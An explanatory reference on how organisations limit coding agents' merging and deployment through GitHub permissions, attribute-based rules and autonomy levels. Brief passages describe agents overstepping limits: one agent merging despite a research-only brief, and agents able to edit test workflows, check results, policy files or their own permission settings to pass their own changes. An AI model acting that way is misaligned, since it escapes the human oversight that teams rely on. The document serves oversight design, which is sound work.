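# Attribute-based rules and autonomy levels for what coding agents may merge or deploy without a human

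## How a code change reaches production and what a coding agent can do along the way

A coding agent is an AI system that edits code and runs tools over many steps, usually after a person describes a task in ordinary language. Examples include Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI), GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Devin. Early coding assistants suggested lines that a programmer accepted or ignored. An agent whose account has the right permissions can propose a finished change, approve a change, add it to the shared code and, in some set-ups, release it to users. Organisations that use agents must therefore decide which of these steps an agent may take without a person.

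An attribute-based rule is one way to decide whether a coding agent may merge or deploy a change without a human. It uses facts about the change, such as which files it touches, how many lines it alters and a model's estimate of its risk. An autonomy level sets how far an agent may take a given kind of action before a person must decide. Both apply at particular points as a change moves from a programmer's machine to the running product.

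### From branch to merge

Suppose an online shop waits 30 seconds for a bank to confirm a card payment, and a developer asks an agent to cut the wait to 10. This requires changing one line in a settings file. The shop's code is in a repository (a store of files with their full history) on the hosting platform GitHub. The agreed version of the code is on a branch called main. A branch is a parallel line of work, so the agent can create a new one, edit the line there and save the edit as a commit (a recorded snapshot) without changing main.

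How much further the agent can go depends first on its account's role. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five standard roles: read, triage, write, maintain and admin. People who contribute code ordinarily have the write role. An agent with that role can push commits to the repository's branches. If nobody has protected main, the agent could change the payment setting there directly and skip every step that follows.

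Most teams want a change to be proposed before it is merged. A pull request, which Meta calls a diff, is a proposed set of changes with a page where people and programs can comment on it. Even an account with only read access can propose changes from its own copy of the repository. An account with write access can also mark a draft as ready for review and request reviewers.

Automated tests then run on the proposal. A required check is a test run that must pass before the change can be merged. An agent with the write role can create, edit, re-run and cancel the workflows, the scripts that run the tests, so it has considerable influence over whether its own change passes. GitHub's *About protected branches* states that any person or program with write permission can set the result of any check, unless an administrator has named one application as the only accepted source. In the shop's case,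 the tests pass without tampering because the simulated bank in the test suite responds immediately and never reaches the 10-second limit.

Next, a reviewer reads the change and records a verdict. An agent with write access can approve other accounts' pull requests, and its approval can count towards a required number of approvals. An approval should refer to the pull request's latest commit, called the head revision, because the agent may push another commit after the review. GitHub can cancel an approval when the proposed code changes, but a team has to turn that setting on.

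Merging adds the proposed change to the shared branch. Meta calls this landing. An account with write access can merge a change itself or turn on automatic merging, in which case GitHub completes the merge as soon as the remaining conditions are met, whether or not anyone is watching.

### Branch protection and code owners

Branch protection is a set of conditions that GitHub enforces before a change can enter a chosen branch, such as two approvals, a passing test run, or both. Only administrators and people they have delegated that power to can change the conditions, so an account with only write access cannot. By default, the conditions do not apply to administrators, so an agent using an administrator's account may be able to merge without any approval.

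A code owner is a person or team responsible for listed files. If the shop names its payments team as owner of the payments folder and requires owners' reviews, even the one-line change cannot merge until that team approves it. According to the role table, accounts with write access can define code owners as well as act as them, so the ownership list also needs protection.

Both mechanisms work only if someone has configured them. Farrag and Saber (2026) infer from GitHub's instructions that required approvals and code-owner reviews are off until an administrator enables them. Their preprint, *Where Accountability Lives*, compares the documentation and contract terms of coding tools.

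Vendors can also give an agent fewer permissions than a write account normally has. As Farrag and Saber read the documentation, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on one branch at a time, opens one pull request per task, and cannot approve or merge it. By default, a person with write access must click a button before the test workflows run on the agent's code. The person who assigned the task cannot supply the required approval, so a second person has to. However, a user can instruct a separate Copilot session to merge a pull request once GitHub's conditions for merging are met.

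The other three tools take different positions. Devin's documentation recommends human review but offers merging and automatic merging as ordinary actions. Cursor offers a product that approves pull requests below a risk threshold that the customer sets. Claude Code's documentation advises people to review changes before merging. It describes a default block on merging pull requests that no human has approved only for its "auto mode", and a person can override that block by hand. These positions differ so much that knowing a team uses a coding agent reveals almost nothing about who can complete a merge, though Farrag and Saber studied what vendors publish, not how the tools behave in use.

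The account matters too because several agents work under a developer's own identity. These agents have whatever permissions the developer's role allows, and the account GitHub records may not belong to the person or program that made the decision.

### When merging is also deploying

After the merge, the new payment setting is on main but hasn't reached customers yet. Deployment puts merged code or changed infrastructure into service. Some teams keep merging and deployment separate, letting merged changes collect on main until a person starts a release, often after trying the code in a staging environment, a private copy of the product. Farrag and Saber treat deployment as the last of nine separate steps that begin with the assignment of a task. GitHub lets a team name reviewers who must approve a deployment before it goes ahead.

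Other teams deploy automatically after each merge. Whenever a new commit appears on main, a workflow builds the product and sends it to the live servers, without anyone starting the deployment by hand. Teams do this because it is fast and because each release contains one small change, which makes the cause of a fault easier to find. In such a repository, a rule that lets an agent merge also lets it deploy, whether or not the rule's author intended that.

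In the shop example, some banks take 12 seconds to answer at busy hours. If merging and deploying are separate, a tester may notice failed payments in staging, and the team can revert the change (make a second change that undoes the first) before any customer has lost a purchase. If the merge triggers deployment, the team may not learn of the fault until customers cannot pay. It would then make the same one-line revert, but only after purchases had been lost.

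Deployment can also come before merging. GitHub's branch protection can require a successful deployment to a chosen environment, such as staging, before a change may merge. An account with write access can edit and run workflows, so an agent using one may be able to start a deployment without merging anything, if the deployment is a workflow and no reviewer has to approve it.

### How often agent-written changes merge without a human reviewer

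Agents now write a noticeable share of public code. Amplifying, which runs a public tracker of coding agents, found a visible agent signature on 21% of 1,805 recent public pull requests in its *State of the Coding Agent Market* (November 2026). Its *Agent Trends* estimates that Claude Code's signature alone appeared on about 1.6 million public pull requests in one week in late October, though Amplifying warns that its large counts can swing by 30 to 40 percent between measurements.

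The newest review figures, from the December edition of Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), cover 268 agent-written pull requests that merged between 30 July and 28 August 2026. Of these, 44% had a human reviewer and 56% had none. These figures contradict the claim in the same page's summary that most merged agent work is still reviewed by a human. The sample includes only repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least ten GitHub stars, because private hobby projects would otherwise dominate it.

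Amplifying's *Methodology* counts a pull request as human-reviewed only if a person other than its author appears as a reviewer. If a developer asks an agent for a change, reads every line and merges it from the same account, the change is therefore included in the 56%. The figure measures missing independent review, so it will include some changes that someone read carefully.

The table shows the share of each agent's merged pull requests that had a human reviewer. The data come from two earlier snapshots in Amplifying's *Autonomy*, one for May and June and one for July and August.

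| Agent | 7 May–5 June 2026 | 16 July–14 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 87.5% | 70.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 79.5% |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| Devin | 41.7% | 32% |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% | 32% |
| Whole sample | 55.7% of 230 | 45.5% of 268 |

The samples are too small and uneven to establish that human review declined between the two windows, as the bottom row might suggest. Random error on 268 pull requests is about six percentage points in either direction, the list of agents changed between the windows, and Claude Code moved in the opposite direction from the total. The difference between agents looks more reliable, at least between Cursor and Copilot on one side and Codex and Devin on the other, though each agent's rate is based on a few dozen pull requests at most, on average.

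A much larger study, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), also found little visible human review. It examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in public repositories with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% were reviewed only by agents, and 15.9% had some visible human participation. The 61.4% is not directly comparable with Amplifying's 56% because it includes pull requests that never merged. The study also counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even though a maintainer may have approved it silently.

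When people did take part, their involvement was sometimes slight. Of 11,118 human comments on the agents' pull requests, 28% were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed test. The category for ordinary human review included comments as short as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

Agents may not be the main reason for the lack of human review, though. In repositories with pull requests from both humans and agents, Duma and colleagues saw human participation on 30.1% of 9,616 agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of 5,574 human-written ones. Open-source projects were already letting most changes through without a visible human review. The kind of review did differ. Among pull requests that had any review, people were the only reviewers on 25% of the human-written ones and 8% of the agent-written ones.

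All of these samples come from public repositories. A company can require approvals for legal or contractual reasons that a volunteer project lacks, and outsiders have only partial figures on what happens in company repositories. A 2025 talk at the conference AI Engineer reported that fully autonomous agents accounted for under 0.2% of the millions of merged pull requests in its data, though that count missed agent work committed under a person's name. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's stock-market filing, as relayed by Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index*. Neither figure measures how many of the changes a second person read.

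### Why something has to sort the changes

Human review of every change takes more reading time as the number of changes grows, and a team can start more agents much faster than it can add experienced reviewers. The evidence so far suggests that agent-written code isn't quicker to review, either. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. When changes arrive faster than reviewers can read them, the changes wait or people approve them without reading them.

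Dropping review has risks too. Farrag and Saber cite work by McIntosh and colleagues on three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, which found that components whose changes had little reviewer participation had more defects after release. That is a correlation from before coding agents, and human review is also an imperfect way to find defects. In a Microsoft study that Farrag and Saber also cite, only about 15% of reviewers' comments concerned possible defects. Still, for some changes a reviewer with the right knowledge is the only safeguard. An engineer on the payments team might have known about the slow banks, which none of the shop's automated tests covered.

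A team also can't tell from the outcome of a review whether the change needed scrutiny. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that 81.2% of pull requests with a single reviewer merged, compared with 80.3% of those with several people involved. The team has to sort changes before the merge, using what it can know at that point: where the change is going, which files it touches, how large it is, who or what made it, and what damage it would likely cause. A rule based on size alone would have let the payment change through without review, since it was one line long and had passed every test.

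## Role permissions, attribute-based rules and autonomy levels

A team that sorts changes before merging needs more than roles, because a role is assigned to an account and can't distinguish between two pull requests from that account. For example, an agent with GitHub's write role can merge a new payment setting as well as a spelling correction.

"What an agent is allowed to do" may refer to what its account can do at all (a role permission), whether a particular request may go ahead in the current circumstances (an attribute-based rule), or how far the agent goes before a person decides (an autonomy level).

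The online shop's payment change involves a role permission, an attribute-based rule and an autonomy level. The agent's write role permits merging, but a rule on the payments folder blocks this merge until the payments team approves it. The rule reflects the shop's choice about autonomy, which is to have a person judge every change to payments, however small. Confusing the three would do little harm here because they fit together, but it matters when they conflict.

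### From roles to attributes

Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles and assigns roles to accounts, so an administrator makes most of the decision in advance. When a request arrives, the system checks whether the account's role permits the operation.

Attribute-based access control decides at the moment of the request and can use many more facts. The standard definition comes from the *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published as SP 800-162 by NIST, the US government's standards institute. The guide describes a method that grants or denies a subject's request to perform an operation on an object, based on attributes of the subject and object, conditions in the environment, and policies written in terms of these. The table applies the definition to the shop.

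| Element | Meaning | In the agent's request to merge the payment change |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The person or program making the request | The agent's account, including its role and the fact that an agent uses it |
| Object | The resource that the system protects | The pull request and the branch main, including the file paths and number of lines |
| Operation, or action | What the subject asks to do | Merge |
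| Environment conditions | Circumstances that depend on neither subject nor object | The time of day, or a freeze on releases |

Hu and colleagues regard role-based control as, in some ways, a special case of attribute-based control, because a role is one of the subject's attributes. Role-based control works like a rule that depends only on the role. A rule that uses more attributes might let accounts with the write role merge into main only if the pull request doesn't change the payments folder and no release freeze is in force.

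Their guide is mostly about people who want to open files. In one example, every nurse practitioner in a cardiology department may view the medical records of heart patients, and asking to view a record does not change it. A coding agent writes the pull request it asks to merge, so it influences several of the attributes on which the decision depends, such as the number of lines changed and the files touched. It normally cannot control the time of day or the protection on main.

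### Why roles multiply

If the shop expressed its policy with roles alone, it could need a separate role for every combination of conditions. The policy depends on whether a pull request touches payments, whether it is longer than 50 lines, whether it targets main and whether a release freeze is in force. Each condition is true or false, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations and, in the worst case, 16 roles. One of them would be "may merge short changes to main that avoid payments, outside a freeze". With ten conditions, the worst case is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 roles.

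Security specialists call this multiplication of roles "role explosion." *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (Kuhn, Coyne and Weil, 2010) traces it to dynamic attributes, such as the time of day, which a fixed role cannot express. Fixed roles are awkward for coding agents because nearly all the relevant facts vary with each code change. An agent that opens a documentation fix and a payments fix a minute apart would need a different role for each, and a person or another system would have to switch the role in between.

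Rules can multiply too, since ten true-or-false attributes may need up to 1,024 rules, one for each combination. In practice, one rule often covers many combinations. For example, "Anything that touches payments needs the payments team" covers eight of the shop's 16 combinations.

The more serious drawback of attributes is that they make permissions harder to review. With roles, an auditor can see from a short list what each account may do. With rules, Kuhn and colleagues point out, the auditor may have to run a large set of them in exactly the order the system applies them, and it can be impossible to work out the risk a given position carries. This makes it hard to determine the worst change a coding agent could merge alone.

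Kuhn and colleagues describe three ways of combining roles with attribute-based rules. A program can choose the account's role from its current attributes. The role can become an ordinary attribute with no permissions of its own. Or the role can set the maximum permissions, which rules can only reduce, so the account gets only the permissions that both allow. They favour the third design, with roles based on stable attributes and rules on changeable ones. If four of the ten attributes are stable and six change, the worst case falls from 1,024 to 16 roles and 64 rules.

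Branch protection on GitHub works much like the third design. The write role sets the outer limit, and the conditions on the main branch narrow it. Auto-approval, where software gives the approval that a merge condition requires, satisfies that condition but does not let an account merge without permission. An auditor can therefore treat the agent's role as the outer limit on what it can merge. For an administrator's account, which GitHub exempts from the conditions by default, the role may be the only limit.

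### What published autonomy scales measure

Autonomy scales describe how a person and a machine divide the work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote operation of undersea equipment, and the best-known scale derived from it is the set of levels for self-driving cars. Many scales now exist for AI agents, and the same number can mean quite different things from one scale to another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, sorts these scales by whether they measure the agent's task performance, the agent's role or the user's role.

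*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At level 1, the user is an operator who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and can take over any task. At level 3, the user is a consultant who gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. At level 4, the user is an approver whom the agent contacts only when it cannot continue or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5, the user is an observer who can read the logs and press an emergency stop but has no other control.

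Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy level as a design decision, separate from its skill and tools. They describe one imaginary agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request each time. They also point out that an agent with only a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while one with many tools may stop to ask for feedback.

Two features of the scheme limit its use for merge decisions. First, the user is defined as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent, so a change could have an "approver" without any person having looked at it. Second, the proposed test for assigning a level measures how independently the agent could work, but a team may choose to give it less autonomy than that. The test starts by giving the agent no help, adds help until the agent reaches a chosen success rate, and sets the level by how much help that took.

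Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries*, a training unit on agents in software delivery, has four levels:

- Read-only autonomy lets the agent inspect code and recommend changes.
- Propose-only autonomy lets it create branches and pull requests but not merge or deploy.
- Execution with guardrails lets it run workflows that someone has approved in advance, such as tests, builds and deployments to staging.
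- Human-authorized execution lets it take high-impact actions, such as deploying to production, after a person approves.

This list mixes the type of action with the amount of human control. Autonomy does not increase at every level, since the last level involves more human control than the one before it. Microsoft also warns that autonomy is not one setting. It recommends full automation for documentation and formatting, a pull request with required checks for dependency updates, and code owners' approval for changes to infrastructure or the workflows themselves.

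*Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording what groups of coding agents do, defines five autonomy levels for them. At L0 the agent only suggests code, and a person applies it. At L1 it edits files in a workspace, and by L2 it no longer needs approval for each step. At L3 it runs sessions and sub-agents that build on one another's work while a person audits samples. At L4 it may "merge and deploy within policy", while a person sets the policy and reviews the audit. Each level above L0 requires particular evidence, which for L4 includes a signed record of where each product of the work came from and automatic withdrawal of the level if results get worse. An agent holds a level for a class of tasks and can lose it, for example after a model upgrade that makes more of its claims unreliable. None of the five levels covers the common arrangement in which an agent merges after a person approves.

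*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) comes closer to what a merge policy needs. It defines six levels by what the agent can do without permission and what a human must still approve. It applies these levels to how a team uses an agent, not to the product.

Other scales have little to do with merging. *Five levels of AI coding agent autonomy* (Holkeri, 2026), written for the software-analytics company Swarmia, ranks agents by how much work they do before they return to a person for feedback. Level 4 is for agents that choose their own tasks, and its examples include Uber's FlakyGuard, which repairs tests that pass and fail unpredictably. Over six months, FlakyGuard took on 1,115 such tests and created fixes for 380, of which 197 were merged. It is near the top of this scale even though developers approved the merged fixes.

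*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework, developed at ExxonMobil, that rates what an agent is technically able to do from C1 to C5 and what the organisation allows it to do from A1 to A5. The organisation chooses a permission level no higher than the agent's capability level. At A3, agents carry out tasks under supervision, and an action may go ahead without explicit approval if people can reverse it or otherwise limit the damage. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's commits to a repository as reversible, but this is reasonable only where merged code waits for a later release.

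The next table shows where each scale puts a merge that no person has approved.

| Scale | What rises with the level | A merge without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | How little the user takes part | Level 4, if the user has not asked to approve merges, or level 5 |
| Microsoft | No single quantity | Not in the four levels; permitted for low-risk changes in the second phase of a suggested rollout |
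| *Soei* | The agent's authority and the evidence required for it | L4 |
| Holkeri | Work done before returning to a person | Not tied to a level |
| Zheng and colleagues | How much authority the organisation allows | A3 if people can reverse it or limit the damage, otherwise A4 or A5 |

### One scale for each action

A merge policy needs a simpler scale that covers one kind of action at a time. On this scale, only a person counts as an approver. In the rest of this reference, "level" alone means one of these four.

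| Level | What the agent may do | With the payment change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read only | Inspect and report | It reports that a 30-second wait seems long |
| 2. Propose | Prepare the action for a person to complete | It opens a pull request, and a person reviews and merges it |
| 3. Complete after human approval | Carry out the action once a person has approved it | It merges after someone on the payments team approves |
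| 4. Complete without human approval | Carry out the action if the automatic conditions hold | It merges once the tests and rules allow |

Levels 2 and 3 both involve a person's judgement, but they need different permissions. At level 2 a person merges the change, so the agent's account doesn't need permission to merge. At level 3 the account does need that permission, so something other than its role has to make the agent wait for the person's judgement.

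Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether a person approves the action. A level 4 merge is still level 4 even if it has to meet a dozen automatic conditions, such as passing required tests, or get approval from a second agent.

The scale applies to actions because one agent usually has several levels at once, which a single label for the whole agent would hide. For example, an agent may merge documentation at level 4, merge payment changes at level 3 and only propose changes to the deployment scripts. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets scientists use coding agents on shared computers. Its three settings are assist, approve and autopilot. The default is approve, under which the agent can edit files in the user's project folders without asking but must always ask before it submits a workflow to the shared computers. The edits are at level 4 and the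 submissions at level 3, although Thareja and colleagues say they have not moved any class of action to autopilot.

If merging a change also deploys it, an agent with level 4 autonomy for merging in effect has level 4 for deploying, even if the team's policy lists deployment at level 2.

### When the level and the permissions disagree

Suppose the shop gives the write role to two agents. One corrects documentation and merges its own work at level 4. The other works on payments and stays at level 2. A list of accounts and roles would not show this difference, which has to come from a rule or from the agents' instructions. A rule that requires the payments team's approval for changes to the payments folder would stop the second agent from merging there on its own. It would also stop the documentation agent from merging a change there by mistake, a case its instructions might not cover.

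The second agent is less reliably constrained if its autonomy level exists only in its instructions. Suppose its prompt limits it to opening pull requests, but its account can merge and nothing on main requires an approval. GitHub will accept a merge if the agent attempts one, so the limit holds only if the agent follows its prompt. At least one agent has merged changes despite a brief that limited it to research.

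Organisations accept similar gaps for their staff. A developer who is able to merge on a Friday night may still decide to wait for a colleague. Shajari (2026) argues in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that this restraint depends on professional duty, supervision and the prospect of losing a job or a reputation. Agents don't respond to these as employees do, and an organisation cannot assume that an agent will recognise an exceptional case and hold back. Permissions that are harmless for an experienced developer may therefore be too broad for an agent using the same account. Amazon blamed an outage involving its coding agent Kiro on an engineer's broad permissions, not on the agent's autonomy.

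Many coding agents have a built-in permission mechanism that shows the user a proposed command and waits for a yes or no. This is firmer than an instruction in a prompt because ordinary software enforces the wait, but it is weaker than a server rule such as branch protection if the agent can change the mechanism's settings. Thareja and colleagues make their agents ask before writing anywhere in the home directory outside the project folders, because an unprompted write to an agent's own configuration could alter its permissions.

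The opposite mismatch occurs when the policy puts an agent at level 4 but its account cannot merge. The shop's policy might let the agent merge documentation by itself, while its account has only the read role. GitHub blocks the merge, so in practice the agent is at level 2. This is safe until someone fixes it. The quickest fix is to give the account the write role, which is not limited to documentation, so the shop should add a rule for the other folders at the same time.

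In all these cases the agent can do what lies in P ∩ R, whatever its level. The platform refuses any action outside that set even if the level allows it, but when the level is narrower than the set, only the agent's compliance keeps it within the level. A level that no permission or rule enforces is therefore only an instruction. It has some value because an agent will usually follow its prompt, but a team cannot count it as a safeguard for when the agent doesn't.

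### Whether fine-grained rules make levels redundant

If only permissions and rules can stop a merge, autonomy levels may be redundant. A detailed enough set of rules determines whether each request is allowed, refused or held for a person's decision. Level 3 for payment changes is then another name for the rule that someone on the payments team must approve them, and level 4 means that no such rule applies.

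In Microsoft's example of this approach, a workflow reads a risk rating from the agent's plan, runs the plan at once if the rating is low, and otherwise routes it through an environment meant for approvals. The file gives the agent more autonomy on low-risk plans without mentioning autonomy levels. Shajari also includes autonomy in the authorization itself, alongside other limits such as permissions, resources, delegation and approvals.

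The objection is right about enforcement, because a level cannot block anything that a rule could not. Defenders of levels say their purpose is to make clear who is responsible for a decision. Zheng and colleagues tie the allowed level to how much accountability an organisation is willing to accept for what the agent does. They compare this with employment, where someone may be able to do a task and still need a manager's approval.

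On this scale, the likely source of a failure changes with the level. At A3 a person supervises, and a failure is an unwanted action that supervision and reversal can still contain. At A4 people set the goals and limits in advance and do not watch each step, so a failure more often comes from a design mistake. At A5 the organisation has delegated the decision, and the likely source of a failure is its policy and governance.

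A permission doesn't record which decisions a team meant to leave to the agent. Suppose the shop's rules allow any change under five lines to merge without a person, and the one-line payment change goes through. An investigator can see that the merge complied with the rules, but can't tell from them whether the payments team had agreed to leave such decisions to the agent or whether nobody was thinking about payments when they chose five lines. A written autonomy level gives the team something to check the rule against. If the shop had set payment changes at level 3, the rule is wrong and whoever maintains it needs to correct it. If it had chosen level 4, the rule worked as intended and the shop had accepted the risk of a mistake like this one.

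Levels are also easier to read than rules. A lawyer or risk officer can discuss whether an agent should merge payment changes at level 3 or 4 without tracing dozens of conditions in the right order. Zheng and colleagues kept their scale to five levels partly because legal and risk staff take part in their reviews. They apply the framework to one data-engineering agent already in use, which was rated high on capability but deliberately given a lower allowed level. The example shows that reviewers can assign a level, but not that doing so prevents bad merges.

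The reply's weakness is that a level does not name who is accountable. At A5, the organisation that delegates the authority is accountable, but in a large company the payments team and the team that maintains the merge rules could each believe the other had accepted the risk. The shop could solve this without levels by giving each rule a named owner and a reason. If it does use levels, it needs to record who chose level 4 for each kind of change, because that person made the decision a reviewer would otherwise have made.

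## How a rule on branch, file path and change size is evaluated

Suppose the shop decides to let its documentation agent merge at level 4 and to keep payment changes at level 3. To enforce that decision, it needs software that checks each pull request and either allows the merge or holds it for a person.

### From the request to the log

Hu and colleagues divide this work among components they call points, which can all be part of one program or run on separate machines. The table shows where each point would be located for a team that uses GitHub.

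| Component | What it does | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Policy enforcement point | Carries out the decision when a request arrives | GitHub's merge function, which applies branch protection |
| Policy information point | Supplies the attributes | GitHub's interface for programs, which returns the changed files and test results, and any model that scores risk |
| Policy decision point | Compares the attributes with the rules and computes an answer | A separate approval program or policy engine |
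| Policy administration point | Lets people write, test and store the rules | Usually a file in the repository |

In the guide, the software evaluates the rules when a request arrives, but on GitHub a program has usually evaluated them before the agent asks to merge. For example, *policy-bot*, an approval program from the software company Palantir, reads the attributes of an open pull request, evaluates the team's rules and posts the result as a status on the head revision. An administrator makes that status a required check. When the agent asks to merge, GitHub checks whether the status has passed and does not evaluate the rules itself.

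A result computed before the merge can go out of date. New commits don't cause this problem, because required checks must pass on the latest commit, according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*. But if a release freeze starts an hour after the check passes, the commit hasn't changed, so the pass remains until the approval program runs again. A team whose rule depends on a freeze or the time of day needs something to trigger that new run.

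A team can use a general policy engine, which evaluates rules about any kind of data, instead of a ready-made approval program. One such engine is Open Policy Agent, which uses rules written in a language called Rego. Amazon's policy language Cedar could do the same job. Open Policy Agent's *Pull Request Check Policies* gives an example workflow in which a job fetches the list of changed files from GitHub and passes it to a Rego policy, which selects the tests to run. A final job checks that none of the tests failed, and the team has to configure only that job as a required check.

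*policy-bot* reads its rules from the latest commit on the target branch, so a pull request cannot loosen the rule that governs it. The example workflow instead loads its policy from the code that GitHub checks out, which by default includes the pull request's own edits. An agent that changed the policy file would therefore change which tests ran on its own work. A team that adapts the example to approve merges should load the policy from the target branch.

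GitHub can also evaluate some attributes itself. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes the conditions a team can put in a ruleset, a newer form of branch protection. A ruleset can apply to branches whose names match a pattern, and it can require approvals from up to 15 teams, each for its own list of files. It can't set a condition on the number of changed lines or on a risk score. For those, another program has to compute the value and report a required check to GitHub, with that program set as the check's only accepted source.

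The last step is to log the decision. Hu and colleagues warn that accountability could be lost if a system decides from attributes without tying each decision to a particular user. A passing status on a commit is a poor record because it shows the decision without the reasons. To reconstruct a merge months later, an investigator needs the account that requested it, the head revision, the value of every attribute, the version of the rule and the decision. If the rule is a file in the repository, the repository's history preserves its old versions. A risk score is harder to recover, because a retrained model may give the same change a different score.

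### How the answers combine

The agent's assigned level and the attributes of the change may point to different answers. A simple way to combine them is to take the lowest:

L = min(L₀, c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

L₀ is the level the team has assigned to the agent for merging, and each c is the highest level that one attribute of the change allows. The agent then acts at level L, provided its account can merge at all:

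merge allowed = P and (L = 4, or (L = 3 and H))

P is true if the account's role permits merging, and H is true if a person has approved the head revision.

The documentation agent has level 4. If it tries to merge the new payment setting, the branch and the change size may each allow level 4, but the payments folder allows only level 3. The lowest of these four levels is 3, so the agent waits for the payments team. The shop's other agent has level 2, so it cannot merge even a spelling correction for which every attribute allows level 4.

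When the agent's level is the minimum across the attributes, the order in which the software reads them makes no difference, and adding an attribute can lower the level but never raise it. GitHub combines overlapping rulesets in a similar way. If one ruleset requires three reviews and another requires two, the branch requires three. GitHub's *About rulesets* explains that rulesets have no priority and that the most restrictive version of a rule applies.

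The disadvantage is that a reassuring attribute cannot make up for a worrying one, so a change that is one line over the size limit fails the rule even if its risk score is very low. The number of automatic merges also falls quickly as conditions are added. If five independent conditions each held for 80% of changes, only about 33% of changes (0.8⁵) would satisfy all five. A team could use a weighted total instead, so that a low risk score offsets a large size, but then a small size and a low risk score might also outweigh the fact that a change touches payments.

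A required check also has only two useful results, satisfied or not, while the formula distinguishes several levels. *policy-bot* handles this by joining rules with "or". The shop could write one rule that passes when a person has approved and another that passes when all the automatic conditions hold. A low-risk change then passes by itself, and any other change waits for a person. The automatic conditions must all be in the same rule. If each were a separate alternative, a change to payments could pass merely because it was short. *Trust Levels for Coding Agents*, a post from the authorization company Permit.io, describes a decision component with four possible results: allow, allow with conditions, ask for approval, or deny.

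Neither kind of check can enforce level 2 by itself. *policy-bot* can check who opened a pull request, but it posts its result before anyone tries to merge, and that result doesn't depend on who is merging. Once a person has approved the pull request, the agent's account can merge it, just as the person's can. To keep an agent at level 2, the organization has to withhold the agent's permission to merge, which makes P false.

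### Branch as a stand-in for consequence

Branch, file path and change size are indirect measures of risk. The target branch indicates the likely consequences of a mistake, because a merge into main affects colleagues and perhaps customers, while a merge into an experimental branch usually affects nobody.

Some teams deploy code whenever it is merged into main, and others release from a separate branch. The rule checks only the branch name, so it has to be updated whenever the deployment arrangement changes. It also depends on exact spelling. GitHub's documentation gives the pattern `releases/**/*` for branches whose names start with "releases/", which doesn't cover a branch named `release-2`.

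An agent's changes may also reach main in two steps. For example, the agent might merge 30 small payment changes into an unprotected branch called `checkout-redesign`, and a developer might later propose merging that branch into main. The rule on main would still apply, but the payments team would have to review all 30 changes in one large pull request.

GitHub attaches a status to a commit, and the same commit can be the head of two pull requests, one into an experimental branch and one into main. A pass for the experimental branch must not count for main, so the approval program has to keep a separate result for each target branch.

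### Path as a stand-in for sensitivity

File paths show which part of the product a change touches. Microsoft advises teams to treat the folders for workflows, infrastructure and security as high risk by default, and calls them "small diff, big consequence" areas. For example, one line in a workflow file can determine whether the tests run.

A path rule works to the extent that the folders match the sensitive functions, which they often don't. The shop's payment code might round prices with a function in a folder called `common`, and a change there would alter what customers pay without touching the payments folder. Open Policy Agent's example handles a version of this problem with a policy that names three shared build files and runs both the frontend and backend tests if any of them changes, but someone had to know that those files mattered to list them.

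Documentation and test folders can contain risky files, even though they seem the safest. A published plan for Archetype, an open-source software framework, sorts pull requests into tiers by path. The lowest tier, described as having zero runtime impact, includes every Markdown file (a common format for documentation). The plan also refers to `CLAUDE.md`, a Markdown file that instructs coding agents not to modify the core engine without explicit approval. A change to those instructions would therefore fall into the lowest tier unless the plan made an exception.

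Changing a test can affect customers indirectly, because tests determine which other changes can reach them. If an agent deletes a failing test for the login page, it changes only the tests folder, but the next faulty login change will pass. Archetype's plan reduces this danger by placing the tests for its core engine in the same top tier as the engine. Auto-merging is off by default in that project, and the automatic sorting was still a proposal when the project published the plan, so there are no results to judge the sorting by.

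### Size as a stand-in for how hard a change is to check

Few people read a 900-line change as carefully as a 20-line one. Size is also useful in a rule because software can measure it. The merge tool Mergify has let rules use the numbers of added, deleted and modified lines since 2024 (Mergify, *Expose the number of added/deleted/modified lines*, 2024).

A size rule must define how changed lines are counted. Git, the system that stores the history, records an edited line as one deletion and one addition, so *policy-bot*'s total for the shop's one-line payment change is two. *policy-bot* also treats a size condition as met if any of its listed limits holds. A change that adds 5,000 lines and deletes none would therefore pass a rule with limits of fewer than 100 additions and fewer than 100 deletions. Setting a limit on the total instead avoids this problem.

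The evidence that size predicts defects comes from research on just-in-time defect prediction, which estimates, when a change is committed, whether it will introduce a defect. In 2000, Mockus and Weiss proposed predicting defects for individual changes. In 2013, Kamei and colleagues set out 14 measures of a change, covering its size, its spread across files, its purpose, the history of the files and the developer's experience. *KG-Commit* (2026) still describes such measures as standard.

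In 2021, Zeng and colleagues published LApredict, a model that predicts defects from the size of a change. *Bridging Expert Knowledge with Deep Learning Techniques for Just-In-Time Defect Prediction* (2024) describes it as a logistic regression with a single input, the number of added lines. The more lines a commit adds, the higher the defect probability the model predicts. LApredict outperformed the existing methods of its time, including complex ones that processed the code itself.

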